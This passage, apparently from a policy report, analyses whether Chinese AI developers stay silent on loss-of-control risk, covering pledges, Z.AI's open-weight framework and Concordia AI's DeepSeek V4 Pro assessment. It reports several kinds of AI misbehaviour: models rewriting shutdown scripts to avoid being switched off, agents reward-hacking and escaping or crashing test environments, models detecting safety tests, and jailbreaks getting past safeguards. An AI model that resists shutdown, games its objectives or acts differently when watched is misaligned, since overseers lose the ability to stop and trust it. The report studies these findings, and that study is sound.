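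China had no general AI law in August 2026, when Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that the country was speeding up research into broader legislation. Chinese companies have therefore had few legal duties concerning loss of control, although they have had a good deal of official language on the subject to borrow.

### The attack on calls to slow down

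The strongest evidence of a political limit comes from September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier AI, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. The next day, *Global Times*, which the party's *People's Daily* owns, published the "Cold War playbook" editorial.

According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), the editorial objected to three measures Amodei proposed: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking machinery from China, acting against distillation (training a model on the answers of a more advanced one), and protecting American models' parameters from theft. He wanted American companies to slow down while their government kept Chinese companies behind. A Chinese newspaper could object to that plan without thinking that AI is safe or that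 a slower pace is always wrong.

In the editorial itself, the editors treated loss of control as a danger real enough to count against the American plan. They wrote that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", as quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

*China Daily* took a similar position on Monday. Its editorial said the Americans wanted to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the editorial also said that treating AI as a zero-sum race made it harder to cooperate on the risks, and it looked forward to talks between the two governments.

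TC260 released version 3.0 the same day. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* noted that the committee had warned of the same self-improvement that Amodei cited as a reason for caution. An official body and a state newspaper could therefore agree with part of his assessment of the risk, even though the newspaper rejected the slowdown he called for.

The foreign ministry's tone changed within a day. On Monday its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering". On Tuesday, asked about the same warnings, he said countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards" to keep AI from getting out of control (PTI, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026). Guo also said no country or company could find effective solutions alone. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, interprets Beijing's position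 as a demand for an equal part in setting the standards, which fits both statements.

*Global Times* continued to attack both the export controls and the idea of slowing down. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted an expert who called the rhetoric about China "hostile" and "groundless". Two days later, in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quoted the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who predicted that no company would really slow down and said each wanted only its rivals to. Another expert called the warnings about runaway AI a "packaged narrative" to protect investors' interests.

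These remarks would worry a Chinese founder more than the editorials would, because they dismiss talk of runaway AI itself as a cover for business interests. But the experts were discussing American companies' motives, and nothing in these articles targeted a Chinese developer.

### A forbidden conclusion?

If officials discuss loss of control freely, perhaps the authorities restrict which conclusions people can publicly draw from it. The most sensitive conclusions seem to be that AI could cause human extinction, that development should slow down, and that China's own policy is wrong.

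Chinese authorities clearly allow some people to warn publicly about existential risk from AI. Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI poses a risk of human extinction. MIRI's source for the speech is *Global Times*, the newspaper that attacked Amodei three years later. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has called for attention to "existential risks" and warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Both men help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, so these views have not kept them out of official work.

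Chinese officials still do not usually frame AI risk in terms of extinction. CNA reports that Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as a powerful technology that standards and state supervision can contain. Concordia AI's Brian Tse told the broadcaster that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". A company that wanted to avoid trouble could follow the official framing and leave extinction out of its safety policy without weakening the policy much, because most of the tests would be the same.

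Support for slowing AI development has also appeared in public. Zeng signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts to build itself"), an *Economic Observer* column that the business site Huxiu republished in July 2026, proposed five levels of regulation for AI that helps to improve AI. Ordinary research assistance would need no extra limits. At the fourth level, where AI does most of the research, a developer would need a special licence and continuous audits. At the fifth, full recursive self-improvement, the column proposed banning unsupervised development in principle and requiring international assessment of every experiment.

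The column mentioned human extinction but called it a distant worry and spent more time on cyber attacks and an arms race. It also argued that competition gives companies no reason to slow down by themselves. Amodei made a similar argument in his essay two months after the column appeared in the Chinese business press.

Reporting on the debate also continued after the state-media attacks. On 23 September the Shanghai news site The Paper published *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* ("When AI starts upgrading itself, how can humans keep hold of the wheel?") (Zhang, 2026), which quoted Amodei on self-improvement and reported Altman's view that the benefits of pacing development would outweigh the drawbacks. Ma Xingjun, a researcher at Fudan University, said that predictions of an AI apocalypse were exaggerated, but he attributed the calls for a slowdown partly to a real fear that powerful agents could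 escape control and attack computer systems. He also said that safety had to advance together with capability.

All these examples are weaker evidence of open debate because nobody in them argues that DeepSeek or Alibaba should delay a model, or that the Chinese government has chosen the wrong pace. In March 2023 the systems nearest to the limit in the open letter were American, so a pause would have harmed China little and might have helped it catch up. The Huxiu column associates early self-improvement with Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and the article in The Paper is also mostly about American laboratories.

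A limit on the third conclusion, criticism of national policy, is therefore the most plausible of the three. It would fit the general rule in Chinese public debate that experts can speak more freely until the leadership has settled on a position. TC260's statement that innovation is the first priority looks like a settled position. But the only direct evidence for such a limit is that nobody criticizes national policy in a fairly small set of texts. Some Chinese researchers may simply agree with their government that the country can develop AI quickly and safely.

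### Evidence of restrictions on companies

The sources cited here document no order to a Chinese company to keep quiet about loss of control, no deleted safety policy and no ban on interviews about the subject. But none of them is an investigation into whether such things happened. Most are official texts or news reports about those texts, which would be unlikely to mention a private instruction.

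The best-known restriction on people in the industry concerns travel. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States because they might be detained there or reveal secrets about China's progress. If the report is right, officials were willing to limit what founders did for reasons of national security. The report doesn't show that officials objected to safety policies, and the travel advice doesn't prevent a founder from publishing one.

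Some evidence suggests that officials wanted companies to disclose more. In July 2025 CAICT, the ministry think tank, released a new version of its industry safety commitments with Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and others. According to ITHome's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), the new text added the prevention of frontier AI risks. CAICT said it would work with signatories to put the commitments into practice through measures including disclosure and testing. A general order against discussing such risks would be hard to reconcile with a state institute asking companies to disclose how they handle them.

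An official could welcome a company's description of its safety tests and still privately suggest, in a meeting about registering a new model, that it leave out a particular result, such as a failed test. Such advice would leave no public record, and the company would have good reason not to mention it. The lack of documented cases is therefore evidence against a general, widely communicated ban, which somebody would probably have leaked, but almost no evidence against occasional private pressure.

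Chinese authorities do not appear to ban all discussion of loss of control, since officials, scientists and newspapers have all discussed it publicly in Chinese. If the authorities permit such discussion selectively, their decisions must depend on more than the topic. A private company might still run a political risk by announcing that its own model had nearly escaped control, or by citing that danger to argue that China should develop AI more slowly.

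A safety policy doesn't require either of these statements. A company could use TC260's vocabulary to explain what it tests for, and promise to hold back any model that fails. That promise has a Chinese precedent, because the Shanghai framework tells developers to suspend the development or deployment of a model in the red zone. Fear of the authorities could explain why a company withholds its worst test results, but it is a much weaker explanation for having no policy.

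## What the commercial laboratories have published

Until the summer of 2026, China's main commercial laboratories had published pledges and research papers that touched on severe risks, but no safety policy that outside reviewers could find. Z.AI, Moonshot and Tencent then began to limit what particular models could do or who got early access to them. In November, Z.AI and Concordia AI published a risk framework for open-weight models, and Concordia AI released an assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model that DeepSeek had paid for. Both documents cover loss of control to some extent, but no company promises in either what it will do if one of its own models turns out to be dangerous.

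### The pledges of 2024

Z.AI made the strongest promise of this group in May 2024, when it was still called Zhipu and signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. MiniMax signed later. The signatories promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would state which levels of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below them. If it couldn't keep a model below those levels, it would not develop or release it.

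Z.AI missed the deadline. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until June 2026, sixteen months after the Paris summit, and still found no framework from the company.

The Chinese industry pledge of December 2024 required less than the Seoul pledge. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other signatories promised to make specific teams responsible for safety, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their systems and study frontier risks. They did not have to define a dangerous level of capability or publish a framework by any date. A company could therefore keep this pledge while staying silent in the sense used here, which Z.AI could not do under the Seoul pledge.

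### Research papers and model reports

DeepSeek's 2025 paper in *Nature* on its R1 model contains some of the frankest safety material from a Chinese company. DeepSeek admitted that further training could weaken the model's protections and discussed jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals. Tse and colleagues cite the paper for the point that better reasoning makes a jailbroken model more practical to misuse. But this warning concerned misuse, not loss of control, and came eight months after DeepSeek released R1's weights for download in January 2025.

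DeepSeek did not regularly make such disclosures. It released its V3.2 model in December 2025 with documentation that mentioned no pre-release safety tests, according to *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. DeepSeek might have run tests and kept the results private, as the article acknowledged, but outsiders had no way to tell.

Technical papers from Chinese laboratories contain some evidence of agents misbehaving. Colville reviewed these papers in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, written for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. He found accounts of agents that used network connections left open in their test environments, and of some that crashed a company's internal systems. The common cause was reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to raise its score without doing the task as intended. Alibaba's Qwen team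 concluded in a June paper that this was an "inevitable consequence" of training a model hard on an imperfect goal.

Colville found no paper in which a Chinese laboratory admitted that an agent had broken out of a properly secured environment or caused a security incident at another organisation. This is weak evidence that no such incident occurred, because Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026, the news came from researchers. Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

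Tencent was more forthcoming in October 2026, when it disclosed that AI agents it used to test other developers' models had browsed the web in ways it had not intended. Researchers said that agents linked to Tencent Cloud had sought information from Amap, Alibaba's map service. Tencent replied that its Hunyuan models were not involved and that it had found no deliberate targeting, and it promised tighter control of agents' internet access. The incident was a small example of the problem that safety policies are supposed to address, and Tencent discussed it publicly, though the researchers' findings may have forced it to.

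### Limits on particular models, August to November 2026

Z.AI delayed its GLM-5.3 model by two weeks in August 2026 for additional safety tests, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. It then released the model in stages, first to security partners and then more widely, including through the API (the connection that lets customers' software use a model on the developer's servers). It released the weights last.

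The order matters because Z.AI could still change its mind at every stage except the last. If a security partner had found that GLM-5.3 could break into a common type of server, the partner could have warned the manufacturer before criminals had the model. Z.AI could also have withheld the weights and continued selling access.

Later tests by outsiders raise doubts about the final stage. Irregular, a security research firm, tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated multi-step attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, and refused none of the offensive tasks. In tests by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software vulnerabilities in 12 per cent of attempts, against 14 per cent for Anthropic's own Mythos, which the company restricts access to for fear of misuse. Anthropic also found that fairly simple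 techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards.

Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so its comparison deserves some caution. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology gave a less alarming estimate, putting GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading American systems. Irregular's tests also show a clear gap to the frontier, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment that is not quite comparable. Even so, Z.AI's staged release delayed public access to a strong hacking tool and did little to make it safer after release.

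Z.AI also kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had identified, all of which it claimed were already public. The list later disappeared from its website, where the company now says that future findings will go through state vulnerability databases. Colville takes this as a sign that even a company willing to disclose needs the government's permission. China has special rules on who may publish software vulnerabilities, so the episode is better evidence of limits on disclosing security flaws than of limits on publishing safety policies.

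Moonshot limited the offensive cyber capabilities of its newest model in October. Tencent gave more detail when it released Hy4 on 4 November. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company confined the model's cybersecurity training to defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws, and left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Tencent's specialists found no sign of a higher risk that Hy4 would help users break into software, and judged that it could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. Two outside firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, also tested the model before release.

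Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a sensible choice for a company that publishes its model weights, as Tencent does. Tse and colleagues call it one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never learned. The protection is incomplete because a user can still supply a hacking manual as input.

Tencent promised to publish a report on its safety tests together with the weights. It also said it was "committed to a more responsible approach" to training and release. That statement covers cyber and biological risks but does not specify any test result that would stop a release. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* describes limits on such data as an effort to prevent loss of control. These limits could help, because an agent needs hacking skills to break out of a secure environment. But an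 agent that has been given a password does not need those skills. Tencent also did not say whether it had tested Hy4's willingness to deceive people or resist being switched off.

### Z.AI's framework for open-weight models

Five people from Concordia AI and three from Z.AI wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which names both organisations as its developers. It was published in November 2026. *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*, an article in the Panamanian newspaper Metro Libre, dates Concordia AI's work with Z.AI to September, so the two may have finished the framework some weeks before publication. They can't have finished it before 14 September, because it cites the TC260 framework of that date.

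Tse and colleagues begin with the benefits of open weights. Outside researchers can inspect the model, hospitals can run it without sending patient data elsewhere, and poorer countries can adapt it to their own languages. They want the rules to apply only to open-weight models whose dangerous abilities are close to the frontier, so that the rules don't burden the many smaller ones. The rest of the document explains how a developer could release a frontier model responsibly, a subject in which Z.AI has an obvious commercial interest.

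#### Why the threshold is lower

Under the main rule, an open-weight model crosses a threshold at a lower level of capability than a model that stays on its developer's servers. The simplest reason is that the developer of an open-weight model can no longer use filters, identity checks and account closures to help prevent misuse of dangerous capabilities.

Downloading also lets people change the model. Tse and colleagues divide possible attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced groups comparable to the original developer. Modifying a frontier model takes money and expertise, but a single professional team can remove the safeguards and put the result online, where ordinary users, who are far more numerous, can download it. Setting the threshold by what an ordinary user can do alone would miss this risk.

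The framework judges a model by its worst case after further training, because a model that refuses every question about making a virus might still contain the answers. Tse and colleagues also want developers to estimate, before training, the gap between the model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They cite evidence that this gap grows as models get bigger.

The advice does not specify how much lower the threshold should be. It could also lead developers to count the same problem twice. A developer that has already tested the stripped version of its model knows the worst case, so it does not need to lower the threshold again to allow for stripping. It would still need to lower it because it can't monitor users or withdraw the model. A developer that followed the advice literally might be stricter than intended, although commercial pressure makes it much more likely that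 developers will be too lenient.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers measure marginal risk, or how much danger a release adds to what people can already get elsewhere. Under their approach, a model well below the frontier needs only simple evaluation, one that matches the best proprietary models needs standard tests, and one that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring. This is reasonable for any single release, but if every company reasons this way, each release raises the baseline for the next, and no company ever has to conclude that its own model added much risk.

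#### What each zone permits

In the green zone, a developer may publish the full weights if the risk is broadly acceptable even for modified versions, including those deliberately trained to cause harm. The developer must also document the model and watch for problems through users' reporting channels.

A developer may release a model in the yellow zone only with restrictions or in stages. It can give access to approved researchers and auditors, allow downloads for particular uses, or sell the model through its API while considering whether to publish the weights. Sites that host open models, such as Hugging Face, help check users.

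In the red zone, the developer suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again. If the developer discovers the danger only after publishing the weights, it can no longer suspend the release. Tse and colleagues say the response must then come from hosting sites, businesses and researchers.

The staged release of GLM-5.3 illustrates a difficulty with the yellow zone. Controlled access reduces risk only until the developer publishes the weights, and the developer should not publish them unless the model meets the conditions of the green zone. Staging gives the developer time to check whether it does and perhaps to improve it, but staging cannot make a model safe to download if its risks are permanent.

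Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice without saying which zone it belonged to. Z.AI released it before the framework appeared, so the release cannot have broken the framework's rules, but it would be a hard case under them. A maliciously modified GLM-5.3 would presumably comply with requests to attack computers at least as readily as the version Irregular tested, which refused nothing. Z.AI could answer that hosted American models were stronger, so its release added little. But criminals can't download those models, which is why the framework treats open weights differently.

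#### Why loss of control is missing from the risk list

The framework adopts the red lines of version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, including those for loss of control, but its own list of risks covers only misuse and accidents. Tse and colleagues say they left out loss of control and systemic risks because there is "no substantial evidence" that publishing a model's weights makes these risks worse than proprietary release does. They promise to add them if such evidence appears.

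This choice of scope is defensible. The document is a companion to version 2.0, which covers loss of control for all models, and repeating that material would not have told open-weight developers anything new. The first serious loss of control would also plausibly involve one of the most capable models, which were proprietary in November 2026. Publishing weights even helps with safety here, since researchers can look inside an open model for signs of deception.

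The reason is less convincing. Tse and colleagues accept that ordinary further training can weaken a model's safeguards without any bad intent, and list this as an accident risk. If a model's compliance with shutdown commands depends partly on such safeguards, some customers will remove it by accident, and the developer could not correct the fault in copies it doesn't control. Self-replication is also easier for an agent that runs on a customer's computer, because it has much more direct access to its own parameters than an agent that reaches its model through an API.

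Concordia AI's own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released the same month, offer some evidence that open release increases the risk of humans permanently losing control. The model interfered with its own shutdown more than three times as often without added guardrails as with them, and someone who downloads a model can leave the guardrails off. The tests do not prove that open release increases this risk, and Concordia AI had doubts about the tests themselves, but the framework contains a promise to take this kind of evidence into account.

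The omission also has a practical consequence. Because the loss-of-control red lines still apply, a developer that followed the framework would suspend the release of a model that crossed one. But it would find no advice on how much earlier the warning should come for an open-weight model, although the framework requires an earlier warning for other dangers. The subject does come up near the end, outside the risk list, where Tse and colleagues want developers to disclose how they monitor a model's internal reasoning, in case it forms a harmful intention while giving harmless answers.

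The text offers little evidence that Z.AI avoided the subject for political reasons. The company put its name to red lines for loss of control and explained in print why they were missing from another chapter, which it would have been unlikely to do if it feared the phrase.

#### Whether it binds Z.AI

The framework advises developers in general and does not commit Z.AI to following it. It names no one at the company with the power to stop a release and sets no date for the next assessment. It also accepts that developers with different tolerances for risk will reach different conclusions about the same model. Z.AI could classify its next model as yellow and publish the weights the same day without breaking any promise made in the document.

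In Seoul in 2024, Z.AI promised to say what it would do itself. The framework it contributed to in 2026 is an odd way to keep that promise, because it describes what companies in general ought to do. By the narrow definition used in this report, Z.AI was still silent at the end of November 2026, though it had come closer to a policy than any of the other six. It already has the method, and could supply most of what is missing by publishing a page that says it will apply the method to every GLM model and who will decide on the zone.

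### The assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) appeared on 25 or 26 November. "0813" refers to the version of 13 August. DeepSeek commissioned the work for a fee that the two agreed in advance and that did not depend on the results. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them through the API and interpreted the results. It says that DeepSeek did not review, change or veto the findings.

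Paying for an outside opinion was reasonable in China, where the state offers companies less testing than the British government does. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes did not seem set up to test models itself.

The assessment covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same five domains for which version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework has red lines. Concordia AI compared the August model with DeepSeek's April version and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In all five domains it found DeepSeek's dangerous capabilities below those of both the best proprietary and the best open-weight models.

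Its main concerns about misuse were cyberattacks and biology. V4 Pro could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It scored above human baselines on some biological tests and might help a user who was stuck on a laboratory procedure. It had extensive knowledge of chemistry but did not lead the other models in hazardous knowledge. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It was also less likely than its predecessor to try to persuade people on harmful topics, though still more likely than the other models.

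V4 Pro's safeguards were fragile. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails, meaning protection added around the model, restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the biggest gain on biological risks. With them, V4 Pro matched or outperformed comparable open-weight models. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that FAR.AI, an American research group, had earlier called the model's built-in safeguards brittle.

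#### The shutdown tests

Concordia AI found that V4 Pro had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over a long period. The result that made headlines came from shutdown tests, in which an agent typically works through tasks on a computer and learns that a short program is about to switch it off. V4 Pro rewrote such programs to avoid being shut down in 40 per cent of the relevant cases without guardrails, and in 12 per cent with them.

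A second group, Fangcun AI, got a similar figure for a newer DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. Fangcun's core members come from Tsinghua University, and it tested the model without funding from DeepSeek. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure was 2 per cent.

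That drop suggests the model is not determined to survive at all costs. Fangcun's researchers thought that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". An agent that removes a shutdown script because it would prevent the agent from finishing a task is behaving like one that deletes someone else's files to free up space. This is still a safety problem, because people may need to stop an agent in a situation nobody foresaw, without having given it the right instruction.

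Both groups warn that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. Concordia AI saw this frequently in the shutdown test and in another test of whether agents turn against the people they work for. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* also reports it in models from companies other than DeepSeek, with rates of 60 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and 39 per cent for Z.AI's GLM 5.1 on one measure.

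It is unclear whether this makes the result too high or too low. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, which would make 40 per cent too low. It may also treat an obviously artificial scenario as a puzzle that it is expected to solve by tampering with the script, which would make the figure too high. The comparison between guarded and unguarded runs is probably more reliable than either number, if the model was about equally suspicious in both. The 40 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of how often DeepSeek's agents resist shutdown in ordinary use.

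#### How much the assessment settles

Concordia AI appears to have had some independence from DeepSeek, its client, although it sells advice to AI developers and may want further commissions. It published findings that embarrassed DeepSeek, which would probably have softened the shutdown result if it had controlled the text. Tests by Fangcun and FAR.AI, which DeepSeek did not commission, are consistent with those findings.

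Concordia AI tested V4 Pro through the API, by sending it questions and reading the replies. Tests of this kind give only a lower limit on a model's worst behaviour. In its own framework with Z.AI, Concordia AI asks for full access to the weights and for tests after malicious further training. Jailbreaks and unguarded runs make up for part of the difference, but by the framework's standard this was not a full assessment of an open-weight model.

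The assessment also came too late to affect the release. NVIDIA's *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro 0813* (2026), a page for developers, gives 13 August as the day the model appeared on Hugging Face, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. The assessment followed fifteen weeks later, by which time DeepSeek had also released V4.1 Flash. Tencent had outsiders test Hy4 before release, so the later timing was not simply standard practice among Chinese companies.

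DeepSeek has not said what it will do about the findings, and it did not answer the *South China Morning Post*'s request for comment. The public learned a good deal about one DeepSeek model from the assessment but almost nothing about the company's rules, so a 40 per cent result might lead DeepSeek to delay its next model or to change nothing. At the end of November 2026 DeepSeek was therefore still silent in the narrow sense, even though it had paid for one of the most detailed public safety assessments of a Chinese model.

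### What prompted the November publications

Neither Z.AI nor DeepSeek has explained its motives in any source cited here, so everything that follows is inference from timing, wording and circumstances.

The two documents may have come out in the same month simply because staff at Concordia AI, a small organisation, worked on both. Three of them, Weibing Wang, Yuan Cheng and Brian Tse, are named authors of each. Concordia's involvement does not explain why the companies agreed to take part.

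European law is a plausible influence on the content. The European Union puts special duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the term in the title of the DeepSeek assessment. Its code of practice lists the risks to examine as chemical, biological and similar weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which is very close to Concordia AI's five domains. The duties include evaluation, adversarial testing and reporting of serious incidents, and Tse and colleagues also point out that they apply to open models. In 2026 the European AI Office chose Concordia AI as one of twenty organisations for a workshop on what outside evaluators should have to prove.

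That explains Concordia AI's vocabulary better than it explains DeepSeek's decision. A company that wanted to satisfy European regulators would need a policy of its own, and DeepSeek has not published one. DeepSeek's prospects in Europe may not justify the effort. The Israeli news site ynet reports that restrictions in the United States and Europe have led DeepSeek to concentrate on Africa.

Foreign customers and investors could still have played a part. The United States, Australia and Czechia have restricted or banned DeepSeek on government systems, and an outside assessment might reassure a bank or a ministry elsewhere. DeepSeek also recently raised about 15 billion dollars at a valuation of about 86 billion, so it now has investors to reassure as well as its founder. But a company that gives up its right to veto the findings cannot be sure of good publicity, and ynet concluded that the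 shutdown result would make foreign sales harder. An assessment on those terms was a risky way to promote sales, and DeepSeek's choice makes more sense if it cared about being believed.

Z.AI's stock-market listing is a weaker explanation. The company listed in January 2026, ten months before the framework, and Hong Kong's rules do not require a safety policy. They do require a prospectus to warn investors of serious risks to the business, so the prospectuses of Z.AI and MiniMax are useful for seeing what these firms say about severe risks when silence has legal consequences. Even a frank prospectus would be a limited substitute for a policy, because it concerns shareholders' losses. A company could warn of lawsuits and fines after a misuse scandal without mentioning that an agent might escape control.

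Officials had been encouraging attention to the subject. China began drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which Tse told Reuters would be the first in the world. A company that already has test results and a worked-out framework is better placed to influence such a standard and to meet it. In early November the government warned that advanced models showed signs of escaping human control and could threaten humanity's survival, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026). That warning probably came too late to have prompted either document, but it made it more comfortable to publish them that month.

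Z.AI's most convincing motive for publishing its framework is to protect its freedom to publish weights. In July 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought China might soon change how it regulates such models, because Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and others were catching up with the frontier. A month later Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, and its framework then presented that release as an alternative to keeping weights closed. The framework also opens with a long defence of open weights, which suggests that Z.AI expects rules and would like to help write them.

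DeepSeek's decision is harder to explain. The best guess is that it was concerned about its reputation, since it had been repeatedly criticized over its missing safety tests and Tencent and Z.AI had already brought in outsiders. It may also simply be that some people at DeepSeek wanted to know how dangerous the model was.

The table lists the main documents and statements up to the end of November 2026. It omits ByteDance because none of the sources cited here mentions a comparable document from the company. This is only weak evidence that ByteDance has none.

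| Company | Document or statement | Date | Covers loss of control? | Commits the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI (as Zhipu); MiniMax later | Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Severe risks in general | Yes, to publish a framework; Z.AI had not by June 2026 |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and others | Chinese industry pledge | December 2024 | "Frontier" risks, undefined | Voluntarily, with no thresholds |
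| DeepSeek | R1 paper in *Nature* | September 2025 | No, the warnings concern misuse | No |
| Alibaba | Qwen paper on reward hacking | June 2026 | Only a related behaviour | No |
| Z.AI | Staged release of GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | No, Z.AI cited misuse | For that release only |
| Moonshot | Cyber limits on its newest model | October 2026 | Not directly | For that model only |
| Tencent | Statement on Hy4 | November 2026 | Not directly; cyber and biological risks | To publish a safety report with the weights |
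| Z.AI, with Concordia AI | Open-weight framework | November 2026 | In its red lines, but not in its risk list | No |
| DeepSeek (written by Concordia AI) | Assessment of V4 Pro 0813 | November 2026 | Yes | No |

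## What one state-backed laboratory can show about private companies

Shanghai AI Laboratory published red lines for loss of control in July 2025. At the end of November 2026, none of China's seven main commercial developers had a known safety policy. Anyone who thinks the companies are silent by choice can use the laboratory as evidence, in an argument with four steps:

1. The laboratory wrote publicly about loss of control and suffered no known penalty.
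2. The laboratory faces the same political limits as the companies.
3. The companies could therefore have written about loss of control too.
4. They did not, so their silence is a choice.

The first step is hard to dispute, especially since the laboratory published a second version of the framework a year later. The last step goes slightly too far, because a company that never thought about a safety policy has not really decided against one. But the argument depends mostly on the claim that the laboratory and the companies face the same political limits, and that claim has the least evidence.

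Shanghai AI Laboratory's discussion of loss of control may not show that private companies are free to discuss it too. No rule described in the sources cited here gives state-backed institutes special permission to do so, and Sheehan and Singer found growing official concern about the subject in guidance meant for developers generally. But a political limit is only as strong as what officials can do to someone who crosses it. The regulator can delay a company's next chatbot, while it had no such power over the laboratory's tests of other developers' models.

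The argument is also circular as an objection to selective permission, the hypothesis that private companies face tighter political limits than state-backed bodies, because it assumes that both face the same limits.

### The argument in numbers

A calculation with invented probabilities shows how much one can infer from the framework. Suppose that before July 2025 someone assigned a probability of 25 per cent to a blanket prohibition, 25 per cent to selective permission and 50 per cent to commercial choice. Commercial choice includes companies that saw no need for a policy, since they too were free to publish.

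Publication of the framework would have been very surprising under a blanket prohibition, so we put its probability at 5 per cent in that case. Under the other two explanations, a state-backed laboratory could publish if it wanted to, so we put the probability at 80 per cent for both. Multiplying each explanation's starting probability by the probability of publication under it gives 1.25, 20 and 40 per cent. Dividing each result by their total, 61.25 per cent, gives new probabilities of about 2, 33 and 65 per cent.

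A blanket prohibition becomes very unlikely. Selective permission and commercial choice both become more likely, but commercial choice is still twice as likely as selective permission. The framework was equally likely under both explanations, so it doesn't help distinguish between them. Ten more frameworks from laboratories like this one would not change the ratio.

The documents of November 2026 are more informative because they involved private companies. Z.AI co-wrote a framework that adopts red lines for loss of control, and DeepSeek paid for an assessment that covers the same risk. Suppose the chance of such involvement was 5 per cent under a blanket prohibition, 20 per cent under selective permission and 50 per cent under commercial choice.

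| Invented probabilities | Blanket prohibition | Selective permission | Commercial choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Chance of the July 2025 framework | 5% | 80% | 80% |
| After the framework | 2% | 33% | 65% |
| Chance of the November 2026 documents | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| After both | 0.3% | 17% | 83% |
| After both, if official permission widened during 2026 | 0.2% | 33% | 67% |

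Commercial choice is now five times as likely as selective permission. That result depends on the 20 per cent chance given to the November documents under selective permission, which assumes that private companies were under the same political constraint in November 2026 as a year earlier. The constraint may have loosened, since Xi Jinping had called in July for measures against loss of control and official guidance had repeated his words in September. If it did, the documents would be much more likely under selective permission. Raising the 20 per cent to 50 per cent makes commercial choice only twice as likely, as it was before the new documents, which then no longer help to separate the two explanations.

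Using the higher figure would favour selective permission too much, because a hypothesis that people can adjust after each event will fit anything. Someone who thought permission was equally likely to have widened or stayed the same should use the average, 35 per cent, which gives selective permission a probability of about 26 per cent and commercial choice about 74 per cent. The 50 per cent for commercial choice also needs a defence. If the companies had more to lose than to gain from publishing for years, something must have changed by November, and neither company has said what.

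### Ownership and business

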